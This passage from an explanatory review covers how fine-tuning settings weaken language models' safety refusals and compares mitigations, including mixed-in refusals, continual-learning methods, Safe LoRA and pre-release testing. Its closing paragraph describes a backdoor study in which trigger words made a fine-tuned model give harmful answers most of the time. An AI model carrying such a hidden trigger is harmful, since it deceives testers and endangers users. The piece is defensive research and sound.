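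That model may have been unusually fragile. The researchers did their own safety training on Meta's base model, using 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B chat model on GSM8K at four times the learning rate, and harmfulness rose by less than two percentage points in the most accurate version. They used a larger batch and different prompts, but the same judge model. How well the starting model learned to refuse may matter more than a fourfold difference in learning rate, which supports Taraghi and colleagues' advice to choose the model first.

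### Accuracy pulls developers towards other settings

Developers normally choose among training runs by accuracy on held-out examples of the task. This favours the last epoch, which did little harm in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments because safety had often recovered by then. The objection is stronger for the learning rate. If a higher rate gives better accuracy, a developer who looks only at accuracy will choose it regardless of its effect on refusals.

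The values also don't transfer between models. The lowest learning rate Kim and colleagues tried on Llama-2-7B was $1\times10^{-5}$, five times the highest they tried on Llama-3.2-1B, so a cautious rate for the first model would be aggressive for the second. Even after tuning, ASR on AdvBench ranged from 4.62% for Llama-2 to 18.27% for Phi.

### What providers recommend

Most developers meet these settings in a provider's documentation, where the reasons for changing them concern the task.

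OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, which no longer accepts new users. Existing customers can still train for some months, and OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists three sizes of GPT-4.1. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends leaving the number of epochs, learning rate and batch size unset at first, so that the service chooses them based on the size of the dataset. Customers can then change all three, whereas in 2023 they could change only the number of epochs. They set the learning rate as a multiple of a rate that the page doesn't disclose.

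OpenAI suggests one or two more epochs if the model doesn't follow the training data closely enough, and one or two fewer if its answers become less varied. The only change it suggests to the learning rate is an increase if training doesn't converge. The page that gives this advice contains no warning about safety loss.

In an example in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a job on ten weather questions submitted without any settings ran for ten epochs at a batch size of 1, both chosen automatically, for a total of 100 updates. The guide has a "Safety checks" section with information to review before launch, but the measurements it shows for models saved during training are loss and word-level accuracy. The service keeps only the models from the last three epochs, so a customer could not compare the safety of earlier versions.

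Other providers' starting points differ widely:

| Provider or toolkit | Suggested or example settings for LoRA |
|---|---|
| Predibase | Learning rate $2\times10^{-4}$ |
| Nebius | Learning rate $1\times10^{-5}$, batch size 8, three epochs |
| Unsloth | Learning rate $2\times10^{-4}$, $\alpha$ equal to the rank |

Predibase's *Hyperparameter best practices* recommends lowering the learning rate if training becomes unstable. The figures from Nebius, another hosted service, come from a sample job for Llama-3.1-8B, and users set them in their own request. Vishnubhotla and colleagues took their fixed settings from the documentation for Unsloth, an open-source training library. The two hosted services' learning rates differ by a factor of 20, so advice to "keep to the defaults" can differ greatly from advice to "be conservative".

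### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest addition to conservative settings is to mix some harmful requests, paired with refusals, into the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca for one epoch. The original model gave fully harmful answers to 5.5% of the test prompts.

| Safety examples added | Fully harmful answers | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
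| 0 | 31.8% | 2.47 |
| 250 | 21.8% | 2.00 |
| 500 | 19.7% | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 1.99 |

The safety examples undid between 37% and 46% of the increase. Doubling them from 500 to 1,000 brought no further benefit. There were eight more harmful answers after the doubling, but that difference could easily be chance. Even 1,000 examples made up only about 2% of the training data, so a larger share might have done more.

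A larger share also risks making the model refuse too often, which OpenAI warns will happen if refusals are much more common in the training data than they should be in use. Qi and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless requests in this test, or how well the models had learned from Alpaca.

### Preserving the original model's answers

Methods from continual learning use safety examples more systematically, and some need none. *Unforgotten Safety* compares several on the same Llama-2 model, with safety examples equal to 5% of the task data where a method replays them. Dark experience replay (DER) stores harmful prompts together with the raw scores $z$ that the original model gave each possible next word. It then adds a penalty when the new model's scores $f_\theta(x)$ drift away from them:

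$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z\rVert^2$$

Learning without forgetting (LwF) does something similar with the model's final internal state on the developer's own prompts, so it needs no safety examples during fine-tuning. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), then the task score.

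| Method | GSM8K | Programming | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 66.0%, 24.8% | 46.4%, 20.7% | 6.2%, 95.4% |
| A-GEM | 0.9%, 22.6% | 0.4%, 20.7% | 1.6%, 95.4% |
| DER | 0.5%, 22.0% | 0.5%, 18.9% | 0.7%, 94.4% |
| LwF | 2.7%, 20.4% | 4.3%, 18.9% | 2.1%, 94.5% |
| EWC | 44.8%, 23.8% | 8.7%, 8.5% | 1.6%, 92.2% |

Of these methods, EWC most closely follows the reasoning behind conservative settings, because it tries to keep the weights near their original values. With EWC, the attack success rate on GSM8K was still 44.8%, and the programming score was severely reduced. Preserving what the model computes worked better than preserving its weights.

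These improvements are far larger than those from tuning in Kim and colleagues' experiments, but the researchers did not try gentler settings on the same model. Lower learning rates might have closed some of the gap.

Excessive refusal was measured only when 10% of the training data was harmful. After training on GSM8K with that share of harmful data, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary LoRA. LwF seems a good option for developers without safety data only if their training data is clean. When 20% of the data was harmful, its attack success rate rose to 55.6%, while DER's stayed at 3.5%.

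### Correcting an adapter after training

Safe LoRA, the projection method that Hsu and colleagues tested on dialogue summaries, needs no safety examples or extra training. For each task, Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the most accurate Safe LoRA model with the most accurate ordinary LoRA model. Each cell gives the change in accuracy, then the change in harmfulness, in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
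|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.1, −4.0 | −8.0, −2.5 | −1.0, −5.9 | −0.8, 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7, −3.8 | −4.1, +3.1 | 0.0, −1.3 | −0.1, +2.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B | +6.3, −1.5 | +1.5, −5.8 | −1.0, −43.0 | −0.1, 0.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | +4.8, −1.2 | −1.8, +4.0 | +0.8, −17.1 | −0.4, +1.1 |

Harmfulness fell in 10 of the 16 cases, barely changed in two and rose in four. The two largest falls were for Qwen models trained on ARC, where the judge had been marking single-letter answers as unsafe, so those falls overstate the benefit.

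When the researchers instead picked the Safe LoRA model with the lowest harmfulness, it beat ordinary LoRA in 15 of the 16 cases. This comparison favours Safe LoRA because they still chose the ordinary LoRA model by accuracy, but it does suggest that testing for safety makes Safe LoRA much more dependable, as it does with training settings.

### Limiting damage to individual refusals

A model's average safety can stay high while a few of its refusals collapse. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, try to prevent this by limiting how many safety examples may get noticeably worse. If $\Delta_i$ is the rise in the model's loss on safe answer $i$, they require

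$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ counts the examples whose loss has risen by more than $\tau$, and $\alpha$ is the maximum share of such examples allowed (unrelated to LoRA's $\alpha$). In the main experiments $\tau$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, so the probability of the safe answer may fall by more than about 10% for at most one example in 20.

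Training can't follow the gradient of a count, so they replace each indicator with $\max(1 + 10(\Delta_i - 0.1),\, 0)$. At these values the expression simplifies to $\max(10\Delta_i, 0)$, and the requirement becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(\Delta_i, 0) \le 0.005$$

This guarantees the original limit, because the average would exceed 0.005 if more than 5% of the examples passed 0.1. It is still a limit on an average, but improvements on some examples can't offset worsening on others. It is also much stricter than the original limit. If every example worsened by 0.006, training would break the average limit although no example had come near 0.1.

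When an update would break the requirement, the method makes the smallest correction that avoids it. Entesari and Fazlyab tested it only on data with 5% to 50% harmful examples, so its value for purely harmless data is unknown. At 5%, a Qwen-3.5-4B model trained on SST-2 with the method gave harmful answers to 31.1% of test prompts, compared with 42.5% after ordinary training, and its accuracy was 96.2% instead of 98.5%. The accuracy loss was much larger on GSM8K with 50% harmful data, where the method reached 26.7% and ordinary training reached 63.3%.

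### Which additions a developer can use

The choice often depends on what access the developer has:

| Addition | Safety examples needed | Other requirement | Available to customers of a closed hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in refusals | Yes | Slightly more training | Yes |
| DER | Yes | The original model's scores for them | No |
| LwF | No | The original model's internal states | No |
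| Safe LoRA | No | Weights of the chat model and its base | No |
| Chance-constrained training | Yes | About twice the time per update | No |
| Testing before release | Test prompts only | A judge or human readers | Yes |

A provider could build most of these measures into its own service. Customers who can only upload a file and adjust a few settings are limited to mixing refusals into their training data and testing the fine-tuned model.

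### Testing before release

Qi and colleagues recommend testing every fine-tuned model on a broad set of harmful requests and withholding any that fail. They argue that a company building a tutoring app for schoolchildren, for example, should not rely on the original model's safety, because fine-tuning may have removed it without any visible sign.

A basic test takes little compute compared with a search over 36 training runs. The developer asks the original and the fine-tuned model the same harmful questions and compares the answers. The test should also include harmless questions that sound dangerous, since both gentler settings and added refusals can make a model too cautious. If the developer uses the results to choose settings, the final check needs a second set of prompts.

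If a model gives no harmful answers to $n$ test prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. That is 0.9% for 330 prompts, but 10% for a single category of 30. Checking each category separately, as Taraghi and colleagues advise, therefore takes many more prompts than an overall check for the same precision. Detecting small changes also takes repeated runs, because trivial changes to the set-up can shift the scores, as Fraser and colleagues found.

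Testing can also miss behaviour that someone has hidden. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that each ended in three nonsense words, along with 100 ordinary refusals. The model gave fully harmful answers to 4.2% of the normal test prompts, but to 63.3% when the prompts ended in the same three words. A developer acting in good faith would not plant such a trigger, but could inherit one from a downloaded dataset or somebody else's fine-tuned model.
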